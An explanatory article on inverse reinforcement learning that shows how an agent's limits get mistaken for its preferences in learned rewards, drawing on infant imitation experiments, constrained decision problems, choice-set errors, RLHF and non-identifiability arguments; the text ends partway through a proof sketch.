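# Separating goals from adaptations to limits in reward functions learned from behaviour

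## Learning what an agent wants from what it does

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that use an agent's behaviour to infer what it is trying to achieve. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. These methods produce a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world or each action, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. But behaviour depends on the agent's limits as well as its objective. A limit is anything that narrows what the agent can do or work out, such as a locked door, a weak arm or a false belief. An algorithm that ignores these limits may attribute their effects to the objective. For example, if a person takes the stairs because the lift is broken, the algorithm may infer that the person likes stairs.

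### The head-touch experiment

People face the same problem when they watch each other, and a well-known experiment suggested that they begin to solve it before they can talk. In 2002 the psychologists György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed 14-month-old infants an adult who switched on a lamp by bending forward and pressing it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, and others saw her do it while she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. When the infants got the lamp a week later, 69% of those who had seen her hands free pressed it with their own heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her hands occupied. The sample was small, at 27 infants, and all of them also pressed the lamp by hand.

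The three psychologists took this as evidence that infants reason about the constraint. If the adult's hands are full, her head is the best tool she has left, and an infant with free hands can do better. If her hands are free and she uses her head anyway, she presumably has some reason for it, and the movement may be worth copying. This reasoning relies on a principle of rational action: agents pursue their goals by the most efficient means that the situation allows. Király, Csibra and Gergely write in *Beyond rational imitation* that the principle ties together the goal, the action and the situational constraints, so that an observer who knows any two can infer the third. An observer who has seen only the action, such as a machine that learns from behaviour, has to assume either the goal or the constraints before inferring the other.

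Psychologists still disagree about whether infants reason this way. Bekkering later joined Paulus and others in proposing that posture explains the result instead. An infant who bends down to the lamp keeps both hands on the table for balance, and only the adult whose hands were free had done the same. To test this, they had the adult rest her hands on the table while holding a ball in each. Infants often copied the head touch even though her hands were busy, but they copied it much less when she held her empty hands in the air.

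In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) suspected that the sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket might distract infants from what she was doing with her head. They repeated the two original conditions and got nearly the original rates of copying, 71% when the adult's hands were free and 29% when they were occupied. Another group of infants first spent five minutes playing with an adult who was already wrapped in the blanket. Her hands were just as occupied, but 11 of 15 infants (73%) copied her. This result is hard to reconcile with the reasoning account, because these infants had the most time to notice the constraint. A companion test, which placed distracting smiley faces beside an adult whose hands were free, was less decisive. In that test 8 of 15 infants copied her, a rate that did not differ reliably from either original group.

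Eye-tracking data are also evidence against distraction, though not clear evidence. Buttelmann, Schieler and colleagues (2017), in *Infants' and adults' looking behavior does not indicate perceptual distraction*, recorded where 34 infants looked and found no reliable difference between conditions in their attention to the head action. But the infants' copying did not differ between conditions either, so there was no difference in copying for their looking to explain.

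Király and Gergely, who helped propose the original explanation, have since given it up. Writing with Csibra, they concede that it was close to unfalsifiable, since they had counted both copying and not copying as signs of rational inference. In their new experiment, with 69 infants, the difference between free and occupied hands appeared when the adult addressed the infant by name and made eye contact. There was no reliable difference when infants watched the same action from across the room without such contact. Few infants copied the head movement when it stopped two centimetres short of the lamp and left it dark. In the revised account, infants treat the demonstration as a lesson, and reasoning about constraints has the smaller role of helping them set aside whatever the adult did only because she had to.

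The effect also does not always appear. In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) tested 63 children and found almost the same rate of imitation with the adult's hands visible (46.2%) as with them covered (45.9%). However, the adult did not shiver or say that she was cold, so the children may not have understood why her hands were unavailable. Brain recordings offer some evidence that infants at least register the constraint. In *Reduced Mu Power in Response to Unusual Actions Is Context-Dependent in 1-Year-Olds*, Langeloh, Buttelmann and colleagues (2018) found a different response to head touches than to hand touches when the model's hands were free, but no such difference when tape held them to the table. They acknowledge that general attention could produce the same signal.

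Some recent writing still treats the 2002 result as settled. Huber (2026), in *Popperian Dogs*, presents it alongside a matching experiment in which dogs copied another dog's awkward use of a paw unless that dog had a ball in her mouth. He leaves open whether such selective copying requires any idea of another's mind, or only an evaluation of the visible action, goal and constraint. The infant evidence probably shows that the effect is real but depends heavily on how the adult presents herself, and that no single explanation covers all the results. The logic of the example holds whatever infants do. The movement and the lamp are the same in both conditions, and only the blanket determines whether the adult used her head by choice or because she had to.

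### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Researchers who want a machine to draw this kind of inference usually begin with terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to maximise a reward. Suppose a woman walks from her home to a café on the far side of a park. Her *state* is where she is. Her *actions* at the front door are to go through the park or around it by road. The *dynamics* are how actions change her state. Here, the park path takes her to the café in five minutes and the road in fifteen. Her *policy* is the rule, or the set of probabilities, by which she picks an action in each state. If her *reward* is 5 for reaching the café, minus 1 for every five minutes of walking, the park route is worth 4 to her and the road 2.

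Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form, which goes by the name of a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions A(s) available in each state s, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best policy maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, and the value V(s) of being in a state satisfies Bellman's equation:

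V(s) = max over a in A(s) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In words, a state is worth whatever the best available action yields now, plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. The reward is only one ingredient here. A locked park gate would remove an action from A(s), and an icy path would alter p, with r exactly as before.

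Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function from behaviour, the reverse of reinforcement learning. A typical algorithm starts with a candidate reward function, solves the decision problem to find the behaviour it would produce, compares that with what the agent did, and adjusts the candidate until the two match as closely as possible. The designer usually supplies the states, actions and dynamics, and the algorithm infers only the reward function.

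Imitation learning is a simpler alternative that copies the policy without learning a reward. A pure imitator that had watched the woman in the blanket would press the lamp with its head, whereas a machine that had inferred her goal could use a hand. Learning a reward is attractive because the reward may still apply in situations where the demonstrated movements are useless.

### Noisy choice

Taken strictly, Bellman's equation implies that the woman walks through the park every time, and a single morning on the road would refute the reward assumed above. Real behaviour is less tidy. Most methods therefore assume that better options are more likely without being certain. The usual version is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

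P(a) = exp(β r(a)) / Σ exp(β r(b))

The sum runs over every option b available to the agent. The number β describes how consistently the agent picks the better option. When β is zero the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best option. With β = 1, the woman goes through the park with probability e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²), or about 88%, and by road the other 12% of the time. An observer who sees her take the park on 88 mornings in 100 can work backwards with the same β. The logarithm of 88/12 is about 2, so the park must be worth about 2 more to her than the road. The observer can recover only the difference between the rewards, because adding 10 to both would not change the probabilities. In problems with many steps, the formula uses the total value expected to follow from an action instead of its immediate reward.

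Economists reached the same formula in a field called dynamic discrete choice. In their models the woman maximises her reward without error, but she responds to things that the observer cannot see, perhaps rain or an errand. If these unseen influences have a suitable distribution, her choices follow the Boltzmann probabilities. In machine learning, as Rawat and Rust explain, a common derivation instead adds a bonus for varied behaviour to the reward. The predictions are the same, so a good fit doesn't show whether an odd choice was an error or a sensible response to something the observer could not see. That ambiguity matters a good deal when the question is what the agent was unable to do.

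### Constraints and other limits

Some conditions on behaviour do not trade off against reward in the ordinary way. To represent them, researchers add a second quantity, a cost c(s, a), and a threshold d. The constrained decision problem is then:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where E denotes an expected value and t counts the steps. Let the cost be 1 whenever the woman tramples a flower bed. With a threshold of zero she never does it, however much time it would save. If the threshold were 0.1 and there were no discounting, she could do it on one walk in ten. A penalty works differently. Subtracting 3 from her reward for each trampled bed would keep her off the flowers only until she found a shortcut worth more than 3.

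A formal constraint of this sort is one way to write down a limit, and limits come in several kinds. Suppose the woman now takes the road every morning. The park gate may be locked, which is an obstacle. Her knee may no longer manage the steps in the park, which is a limit of the body. She may believe the gate is locked although the council reopened it last month. She may plan only one street ahead and never work out that the path behind the pond comes out beside the café. The gate may be open, but with a bylaw made by other people that forbids walkers to enter before nine. Or she may like looking in the shop windows along the road. A camera on the road would record the same walk in every case.

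A feature of behaviour is a *feasibility-driven adaptation* if it would disappear when a limit was lifted and the objective stayed the same. If a locked gate, a bad knee, a false belief, the lack of a map or a bylaw is keeping the woman out of the park, removing that limit would bring her back. If she stays away because she likes the shop windows, none of these changes would bring her back. By the same test, the blanketed adult's head touch is an adaptation, since she would presumably have used a hand if she had put the blanket down. The adult whose hands were free had no comparable limit to lift.

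This definition is counterfactual, since it depends on what an agent would do in circumstances that have not arisen. It therefore specifies the right answer without providing a way to find it, and many different reward functions will fit the same record of walks. When limits overlap, one has to imagine them all gone at once. If the gate is locked and the knee is bad, unlocking the gate alone does not change the route, but the detour is still an adaptation.

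### Who infers rewards, and why

Roboticists use IRL because nobody knows how to write down a reward for many ordinary tasks. Rawat and Rust give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Designers also cannot list every circumstance in advance. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that robots outside the factory run into combinations of tasks and constraints that no one anticipated. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

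Economists want to predict behaviour under policies that no government has tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied too little to show what a lower rate would do. Gillingham and colleagues inferred Danish drivers' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then computed what the same drivers would do under other rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. As in the definition above, the objective stays fixed while a limit changes. The method can work only if the estimated preferences do not already include the effects of the tax.

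AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Researchers in the field hope that a system could learn human goals by observing people and then help achieve them. Such a system would often be stronger, faster or better informed than the people it observed, so it would act without many of the limits that shaped their behaviour.

Biologists also use IRL to infer what an animal wants. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied it to mice catching crickets and found that the mice switched among a few objectives during a hunt. In mice learning a labyrinth, the researchers inferred internal rewards that changed with experience. In both cases, the fitted models predicted actions that had been held back from the fitting. But a mouse also gains knowledge of the labyrinth as it learns, so in principle some of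 the change in the inferred rewards could come from what it knows rather than what it wants.

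## How a limit gets written into the reward

### Two cups

A learner can mistake a limit for a preference. Suppose a kitchen has one cup on a low shelf and another on a high shelf. A person takes the low cup 20 times out of 20, and a camera records her choices but not how far she can reach. Under hypothesis H1, she can reach both shelves and prefers the low cup by 3 units of reward. Under hypothesis H2, she prefers the high cup by 1 unit but cannot reach it.

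The Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives the probability of this record under each hypothesis. Under H1 she takes the low cup with probability e³ / (e³ + 1), or about 0.953, on each occasion, so the probability of 20 in a row is 0.953²⁰, or about 0.38. Under H2 the low cup is her only option. The denominator then has a single term, equal to the numerator, so the probability is 1 on each occasion and for the whole record.

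H2 therefore fits better, but not by much. Suppose an observer starts out thinking H2 has a 10% chance of being true and H1 a 90% chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability of H2 after 20 observations is

0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.38) ≈ 0.23

The observer still thinks it more than three times as likely that she simply prefers the low cup. Even this small movement towards H2 depends on how strong a preference H1 assumes:

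| Preference for the low cup under H1 | Probability of the record under H1 | Probability of H2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 0.38 | 23% |
| 6 units | 0.95 | 10.5% |
| 10 units | 0.999 | 10.0% |

With a preference of 10 units, the record barely changes the observer's probabilities for H1 and H2. A longer record would help if he had an independent reason to set the preference at 3. A person who could reach both shelves would then take the high cup about once in 21 times, and 100 low cups in a row would raise the probability of H2 to about 93%. Without one, he can keep H1 plausible for a record of any length by assuming a stronger preference.

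Most learners do not compare the two hypotheses, because their designers have supplied a list of available actions that includes taking either cup. If H2 is true, such a learner will wrongly infer that she prefers the low cup, because a person who could reach both cups and preferred the high one by 1 unit would produce this record only about four times in a trillion. The fit also keeps improving as the supposed preference for the low cup grows, so only the learner's prior, or a cap on the size of rewards, keeps the estimate finite.

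A learner that accounted for the high shelf would have drawn no conclusion about her taste in cups. With only one option available, the probability of choosing it is 1 whatever its reward, so the 20 observations carry no information about the reward. A learner that omits the limit treats them as strong evidence for the wrong answer.

Steinhardt and Evans (2017) warned in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if we wrongly believe an agent could have taken some action, we may infer that it places a high value on not taking it. They found the same pattern with limits of knowledge and planning. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes she knew the opening hours infers that she wanted a walk. In a simulation, Alice had nine days to write a paper and left it to the last day. An algorithm that assumed she planned well, apart from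 random noise, was very confident after six days that finishing the paper was worth less to her than the effort. An algorithm that allowed for a tendency to overweight immediate costs never became confident of this.

Testing such an algorithm's predictions may not expose the error. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on the hundredth. An algorithm that infers she enjoys boring tasks will predict her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. One that correctly infers her goal could score 100%, but a few small mistakes about how she pursues it would make it less accurate than the first. Steinhardt and Evans call it reasonable to object that the details of her work would reveal its purpose. They reply that simpler models had sometimes predicted better than models that seemed closer to the underlying mechanism, and cite the language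 models of the time as an example.

### A constraint rewritten as a penalty

In the kitchen example, the learner has recorded a limit as part of the reward, which makes the limit an *absorbed constraint*. Suppose H2 is true, with a reward r of 1 for the high cup and 0 for the low one, but the learner infers a preference of 3 units for the low cup. If the low cup's reward stays at 0, the high cup's learned reward is −3 instead of 1. If c is a cost of 1 for taking the high cup and 0 for taking the low one, the learned reward is r − λc, where λ, the size of the absorbed constraint, is 4.

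The same form covers constrained problems in general, where d is again the threshold on expected cost. A standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price λ on each unit of cost and look for the right price:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of { E[ Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ c(sₜ, aₜ)) ] + λd }

Here π is the agent's policy. If λ, the weight on cost, is too low, the best policy incurs more cost than the threshold allows. At the right value, λ*, the constraint holds and the agent gives up no more reward than it has to. The last term, λd, is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which is best. The constrained agent's behaviour is therefore also optimal for an unconstrained agent with reward r − λ*c. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the usual conditions for this equivalence, which are that rewards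 and costs are bounded and that some policy keeps cost strictly below the threshold.

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) use the equivalence to make constraints easier to learn in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Algorithms that learn constraints usually run three nested searches, for a cost function, a multiplier λ and a policy. An algorithm that can scale its cost function by any positive number can fold λ into the cost, which removes one search. Hugessen and colleagues prove that if rewards and costs are also weighted sums of the same features, and the set of candidate policies is suitably closed and bounded, the problem becomes an ordinary case of IRL. This helps when the designer already knows the reward r and can subtract it from the result. But the theorem also means that when r is unknown, an ordinary IRL algorithm that watches a constrained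 agent can return r − λ*c, which explains the behaviour perfectly, with nothing in the fit to indicate that it has two parts.

When choices are noisy, as in the Boltzmann model, a finite penalty makes an option unlikely but never impossible, so only an infinite penalty would exactly reproduce the effect of an unreachable shelf. In practice, a moderate penalty comes close. The penalty of 4 units left the high cup with a probability of about 5%, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 20 observations.

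A more serious difficulty is that λ* depends on the task and the dynamics as well as the constraint. It measures how much more reward the agent could earn if the threshold were slightly looser. Suppose the path through the park is worth 4 to the woman on her way to the café, and a short cut across a flower bed is worth 4.5. Her threshold allows her to trample the flowers on one walk in ten. If it rose to two walks in ten, she would gain 0.5 on one more walk in every ten, so λ* is 0.5. Now suppose snow slows her on the path, so that route is worth only 3, while the short cut is still worth 4.5. Then λ* rises to 1.5, although her rule about flowers has not changed.

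A learner that watched her before the snow might record a dislike of trampling the flowers as a penalty of 0.5. After the snow, it would score the short cut at 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 and the path at 3, so it would walk over the flowers every day.

### When the penalty no longer holds

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can reach its destination by a short route worth 10, which passes through a particular state, or by a detour worth 9, which avoids that state. The agent always takes the detour. A learner that knows these rewards can explain the behaviour either by treating the state as forbidden or by adding a penalty of −1 − η for entering it, where η is any positive number. The penalty lowers the value of the short route to 9 − η, which is less than the detour's 9.

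Both explanations reproduce what the agent did. Liu and colleagues then keep the two routes but reduce the value of the detour to 9 − 2η:

| | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| First environment, known reward | 10 | 9 |
| First environment, with the penalty | 9 − η | 9 |
| New environment, known reward | 10 | 9 − 2η |
| New environment, with the penalty | 9 − η | 9 − 2η |

Even with the penalty, the short route is now better by η, so a system that maximises the learned reward goes through the state that the agent had always avoided. A system that had learned the constraint would still take the detour. If η is 0.5, a fall in the detour's value from 9 to 8 is enough to make the reward-maximising system switch routes. A larger penalty would keep it on the detour after a larger change, but the demonstrations show only that the penalty must exceed 1, so they give no reason to choose a larger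 one.

Yue and colleagues worked out when this happens in general. A penalty learned in one environment fails in another if the change in rewards or dynamics raises the long-run value of the forbidden action, relative to the alternatives, by more than the margin the penalty had created. They also tested this in four small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a target without entering certain squares. The reward for reaching the target was 1 during learning and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the four new environments. The chance that the agent took a random step also rose from 5% to 10%. In the new environments, the policies produced with the learned penalties entered forbidden squares, whereas those produced with the learned constraints did not. The higher rewards alone would explain much of this, because with discounting, the benefit of arriving a few steps sooner grows in proportion to the reward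 at the target, while the penalty stays the same size.

The penalties took fewer samples to learn, so a designer who intends to use the reward only in the original environment might reasonably prefer them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise accept that a reward can include penalties for unsafe behaviour, but argue that explicit constraints are essential for the learned reward to transfer efficiently to new tasks.

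Constraints also have weaknesses. Yue and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers only absolute prohibitions, and only in the part of the environment that is off limits both before and after the change. If the threshold is above zero, a change in dynamics can offset a learned cost too, though a change in reward still cannot.

A learned constraint may also depend on the dynamics of the system that produced the data. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that constraint-learning algorithms tend to recover the set of states from which failure is inevitable, rather than the smaller set in which it has already happened. A careful driver keeps away from a wall, but she also avoids being ten metres from it at high speed, because she could not brake in time. An algorithm that learns from her driving would mark both situations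 as forbidden. A car with better brakes could safely enter some of these forbidden states, and one with worse brakes would have to avoid more. Liu and colleagues describe the constraint in their example as independent of the dynamics, which is true because they assume that a single state is off limits, but Qadri and colleagues show that it is not true of learned constraints in general.

In the kitchen example, the absorbed constraint causes errors in both directions. Suppose a robot with a long arm uses the reward learned from the person's behaviour to fetch her a cup. It brings the low cup because the learned reward still includes the penalty of 4 for the high cup, even though the robot can reach it. Then suppose someone replaces the cup on the high shelf with one that she values 5 units more. The learned reward for the high cup rises from −3 to 2, and the Boltzmann model predicts that she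 will take it 88% of the time, although she still cannot reach it.

### Options the agent never had

A learner makes the mistake in the kitchen because it has the wrong list of options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this kind of error systematically in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. A person's choice set is the set of options she actually chooses from, and they examined what happens when a robot assumes a different one. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all she notices, although a cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

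Their method applies the Boltzmann model to whole demonstrations. The robot computes how probable the person's demonstration would be under each candidate reward, given the options it believes she had, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the robot's list wrongly omits an option, the person may choose it, and the robot will see something it thought impossible. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it should then fall back on some safe behaviour. The robot gets no such warning if its list wrongly includes an option. The person in the kitchen will not take the high cup because she cannot reach it, but the robot cannot distinguish this from a decision to leave it.

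They sort the remaining errors by whether the robot's list has options missing, extra options, or both, and by whether the person had access to the best option on either list. To compare the classes, they simulated people and robots in four grid worlds containing lava, a goal and a small penalty for every step, with 24 cases in each class. Regret is the reward the robot loses by acting on its mistaken beliefs instead of the beliefs it would have formed with the right list. It can be negative, because a mistake sometimes happens to bring the robot closer to the truth.

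| Class | Robot's list of options | Could the person take the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Some missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Some extra | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The differences between classes come from a minority of bad cases. The worst case in B3 had a regret of 24.7, and with a standard deviation of 6.4 across 24 cases, the average of 2.059 is imprecise. The ordering still makes sense. Errors in the robot's list are nearly harmless on average when the person can take the best option, but harmful when she cannot.

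For A1 and A2, Freedman and colleagues prove that the harm averages out. Swapping the two lists turns any case in which the robot's list is too short into one in which it is too long, and the regret in the second case is exactly the negative of the regret in the first. If both cases are equally likely, the average is zero. Robots with missing options also tended to be overconfident in their conclusions, while robots with extra options tended to be underconfident.

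The proof assumes that the person would make the same choice from either list, so it does not cover feasibility-driven adaptations, where she would have chosen differently from a longer list. These adaptations fall into B2 and B3. In the three harmless classes, she already has the best option, so the options she lacks do not affect her choice.

Freedman and colleagues explain why B3 is so much worse using the example of a person who has only two routes to choose from, both long and full of lava. She takes the one with slightly less lava. In B2, the robot's list contains both of her routes and some better ones. The robot correctly learns from her choice between the two that she dislikes lava. But the list also has shorter routes with the same amount of lava, and because she apparently turned these down, the robot infers that she likes long walks. In B3, the robot's list may leave out her other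 route and contain only the one she took and several better ones. Her choice is then the worst on the list, so the robot concludes that she likes both lava and long walks, when she actually dislikes both.

The kitchen example falls under B2, since the robot's list has one extra option and that option is the best. The result is still a complete reversal, because B2 usually protects against this only when the person had at least two options, so that the robot sees at least one that she rejected for being worse. The person in the kitchen had only the low cup, and the shopper noticed only one packet. In both cases, the only alternative on the robot's list is one the person would have liked better.

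In a more realistic test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might if they took "goal" to mean the place where one stops. She took a long route that crossed some lava. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and assumed that she had also considered a route that avoided the lava altogether but never reached the goal. This one mistaken assumption produced a regret of 0.666, about three times the average for B2.

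Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, since regret was slightly negative in A2 and a long list makes B3 less likely. A long list helps to include everything the person could have done. It is much less helpful when it adds options she could not have taken, because the robot then has to explain why she seemed to reject each one. They also drew most of their choice sets at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The options a short person lacks are the things on the high shelves, not a random sample of what is in the kitchen, and if the best cups are up there, errors that lead to high regret will be common.

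### Advantage mistaken for reward

Limits can enter a learned reward even when nobody demonstrates anything. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots, people compare pairs of outputs or short clips of behaviour and pick the better one. An algorithm then fits a function g(s, a) to their choices by adding up g over the steps of each clip and applying the Boltzmann model to the two totals. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with more reward, which would make g the reward function.

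Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) doubt this assumption in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. In their example, an agent loses 1 unit with every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. The reward in each clip totals −2, so the usual model predicts that people will have no preference, but most people would presumably favour the first clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, which here means how much worse the agent's decisions were than the best it could have made. The steps towards the goal have a regret of 0, while the steps away have a regret of 4 because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them.

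If people do judge by regret, the function that explains their picks is the optimal advantage function:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), where Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)

V*(s) is the value of state s from Bellman's equation, and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a first and acting as well as possible afterwards. The advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other. Unlike the reward, it depends on the transition probabilities p, both directly and through V*. It compares an action with the alternatives, so it changes when what is possible changes.

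For the woman on her way to the café, locking the park gate swaps the advantages of the two routes, although she values coffee and time exactly as before. With the gate open, going by the park is worth 4 to her and going by road is worth 2, so setting off for the park has an advantage of 0 and taking the road has an advantage of −2. Suppose the gate is locked, and walking to it and back takes ten minutes, which reduces her total by 2. If she sets off for the park, she ends up taking the road anyway, for a total of 0, compared with 2 if she takes the road at once. The advantage of the park is now −2 and that of the road is 0.

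Someone who compared clips of her walks by regret while the gate was locked would favour the road. An algorithm that learned from these comparisons and treated the result as a reward function would treat the park as bad in itself. If the council later opened the gate, the algorithm would still go by road. The road would earn it a reward of zero, while setting off towards the park would earn −2, which later steps could not make up for because no advantage is ever above zero.

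Mistaking the advantage function for a reward does little harm as long as the dynamics stay the same. Knox and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises the exact advantage function as if it were a reward has the same optimal policies as one that maximises the true reward. The best action in each state has a reward of zero, so the best total from any state is also zero, and the agent only has to choose the action with the highest immediate reward. It also learns faster this way, because the advantage function already accounts for later consequences. This may explain why the usual method works as well as it does even though it describes people badly. Good performance in the original environment is therefore no evidence that the algorithm has learned a reward.

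A further error appears when the estimate of the advantage is imperfect. Adding the same constant to g everywhere does not change which of two equally long clips has the higher total, so the comparisons do not determine the overall level of g. That level matters once an agent treats g as a reward. If the agent can collect a positive total by going round in a circle, it will do so forever instead of finishing its task. If every circle has a negative total, it will try to finish even where it would do better to carry on. Knox and colleagues ran the learning procedure 1,080 times in 90 small grid worlds and compared agents that treated g as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest g. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of them the difference was in the direction expected from the totals. Adding clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of zero, reduced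 the problem but did not remove it.

These experiments used fixed dynamics and simulated preferences that followed the regret model exactly. Knox and colleagues mention only in passing that a true reward should generalise better when the dynamics change. How often real systems make this mistake depends on how people compare clips. Earlier work by Knox and others found that regret predicted human choices better than total reward did, but he and his colleagues do not claim that it describes everyone. They do think it gives a more coherent account of chatbot training. Developers typically have the learned function score one reply at a time and ignore the rest of the conversation, which is the correct way to use an advantage but would be a strange way to use a reward.

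## Why behaviour alone cannot settle the split

### Planners and rewards

The learners in the last section went wrong because their designers made false assumptions, such as that a person could reach both shelves. Designers could assume less by having the algorithm infer the person's limits along with her reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this requires some information that behaviour does not contain.

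Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two functions. Her reward function R takes values between −1 and 1. Her planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so p(R) = π, the policy that an observer sees. The planner covers everything that affects how she acts on her goals, including biases, false beliefs and lapses of memory. It can also represent a limit of the body, since a planner that never outputs "take the high cup" produces the same behaviour as an arm that is too short to reach it. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π, and an algorithm that learns from her behaviour has to find the right pair among the compatible ones. To separate this problem from a shortage of data, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy in every state.

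Suppose the person in the kitchen sometimes has a stool. Without it she takes the low cup, and with it she takes the high cup. Most people would conclude that she wanted the high cup all along. At least four other accounts fit her behaviour exactly:

| Account | Her reward | How she plans |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 for the high cup, 0 for the low cup | Takes the best cup within reach |
| Opposite | −1 for the high cup, 0 for the low cup | Takes the worst cup within reach |
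| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Takes the low cup without the stool and the high cup with it, whatever her reward |
| Perfect maximiser | 1 for the low cup without the stool and for the high cup with it, 0 otherwise | Takes the cup with the highest reward |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 for the low cup without the stool and for the high cup with it, 0 otherwise | Takes the cup with the lowest reward |

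In the last two accounts she can reach both shelves all along.

Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build the last three for any policy whatever. The indifferent planner, p_π, outputs π for every reward function, so it fits even when the reward is zero everywhere. For the maximiser, let R_π(s, a) be 1 if the policy takes action a in state s, and 0 if it does not. A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, then reproduces π, and it does so without making a single mistake, because it earns the maximum at every step. For the minimiser, define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Putting a minus sign on both the greedy planner and R_π cancels out:

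(−p_g)(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π

where p_g is the greedy planner. The same double negation turns the intended account into its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, maximising and minimising pairs degenerate.

The indifferent planner also proves that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. A policy alone therefore does not rule out any reward function.

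No policy protects a system against this uncertainty. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and others, which shows that every policy has, under some reward function, at least half the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Comparing a reward function with its negative shows why. If the best policy earns 10 under some reward function, the worst earns 0, and the system's policy earns 7, the system's regret is 3. Under the negative of that function, the worst policy becomes the best, and the system's regret is 7. The two regrets add up to 10 whatever the policy, so one of them is at least 5, and the person's behaviour is compatible with both functions.

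### Why more environments do not help

The stool changes the environment, and all five accounts still fit the behaviour. IRL researchers usually worry about a different ambiguity. If an observer knows that an agent plans optimally, watching it under many dynamics can narrow the reward down to harmless differences, such as a change of scale. When the planner is unknown, each new environment only adds more actions to the policy. The indifferent planner outputs the longer policy, and the maximiser's reward function assigns a 1 to each new action she takes.

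An observer who takes her choices with and without the stool as proof that she could not reach the shelf unaided is assuming that the stool does not change which cup she prefers. This assumption about her reward is very reasonable, but those choices cannot confirm it.

The observer needs P(π | R), the probability of the behaviour given a reward function. To calculate it, he has to average over planners, weighting each by how likely he thought it was before seeing the behaviour. In the earlier example with 20 low cups, he could reach an answer only because he had started with a 10% probability that the high shelf was out of reach.

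### Why simplicity does not help either

Many theories fit any body of data, and scientists usually respond by preferring the simplest. This is Occam's razor, and in most areas of machine learning a preference for simplicity is enough to get round theorems of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that here it is not. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x. Their argument compares each pair with the policy:

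1. A program that outputs a compatible pair needs only a few more lines to output the policy, by running the planner on the reward. So K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c for every compatible pair, where c is a small number.
2. A program that outputs the policy needs only a few more lines to output any of the degenerate pairs. So K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + c′, where c′ is also small, and the same goes for the other two.
3. Together these give K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c + c′ for every compatible pair, including the intended one.

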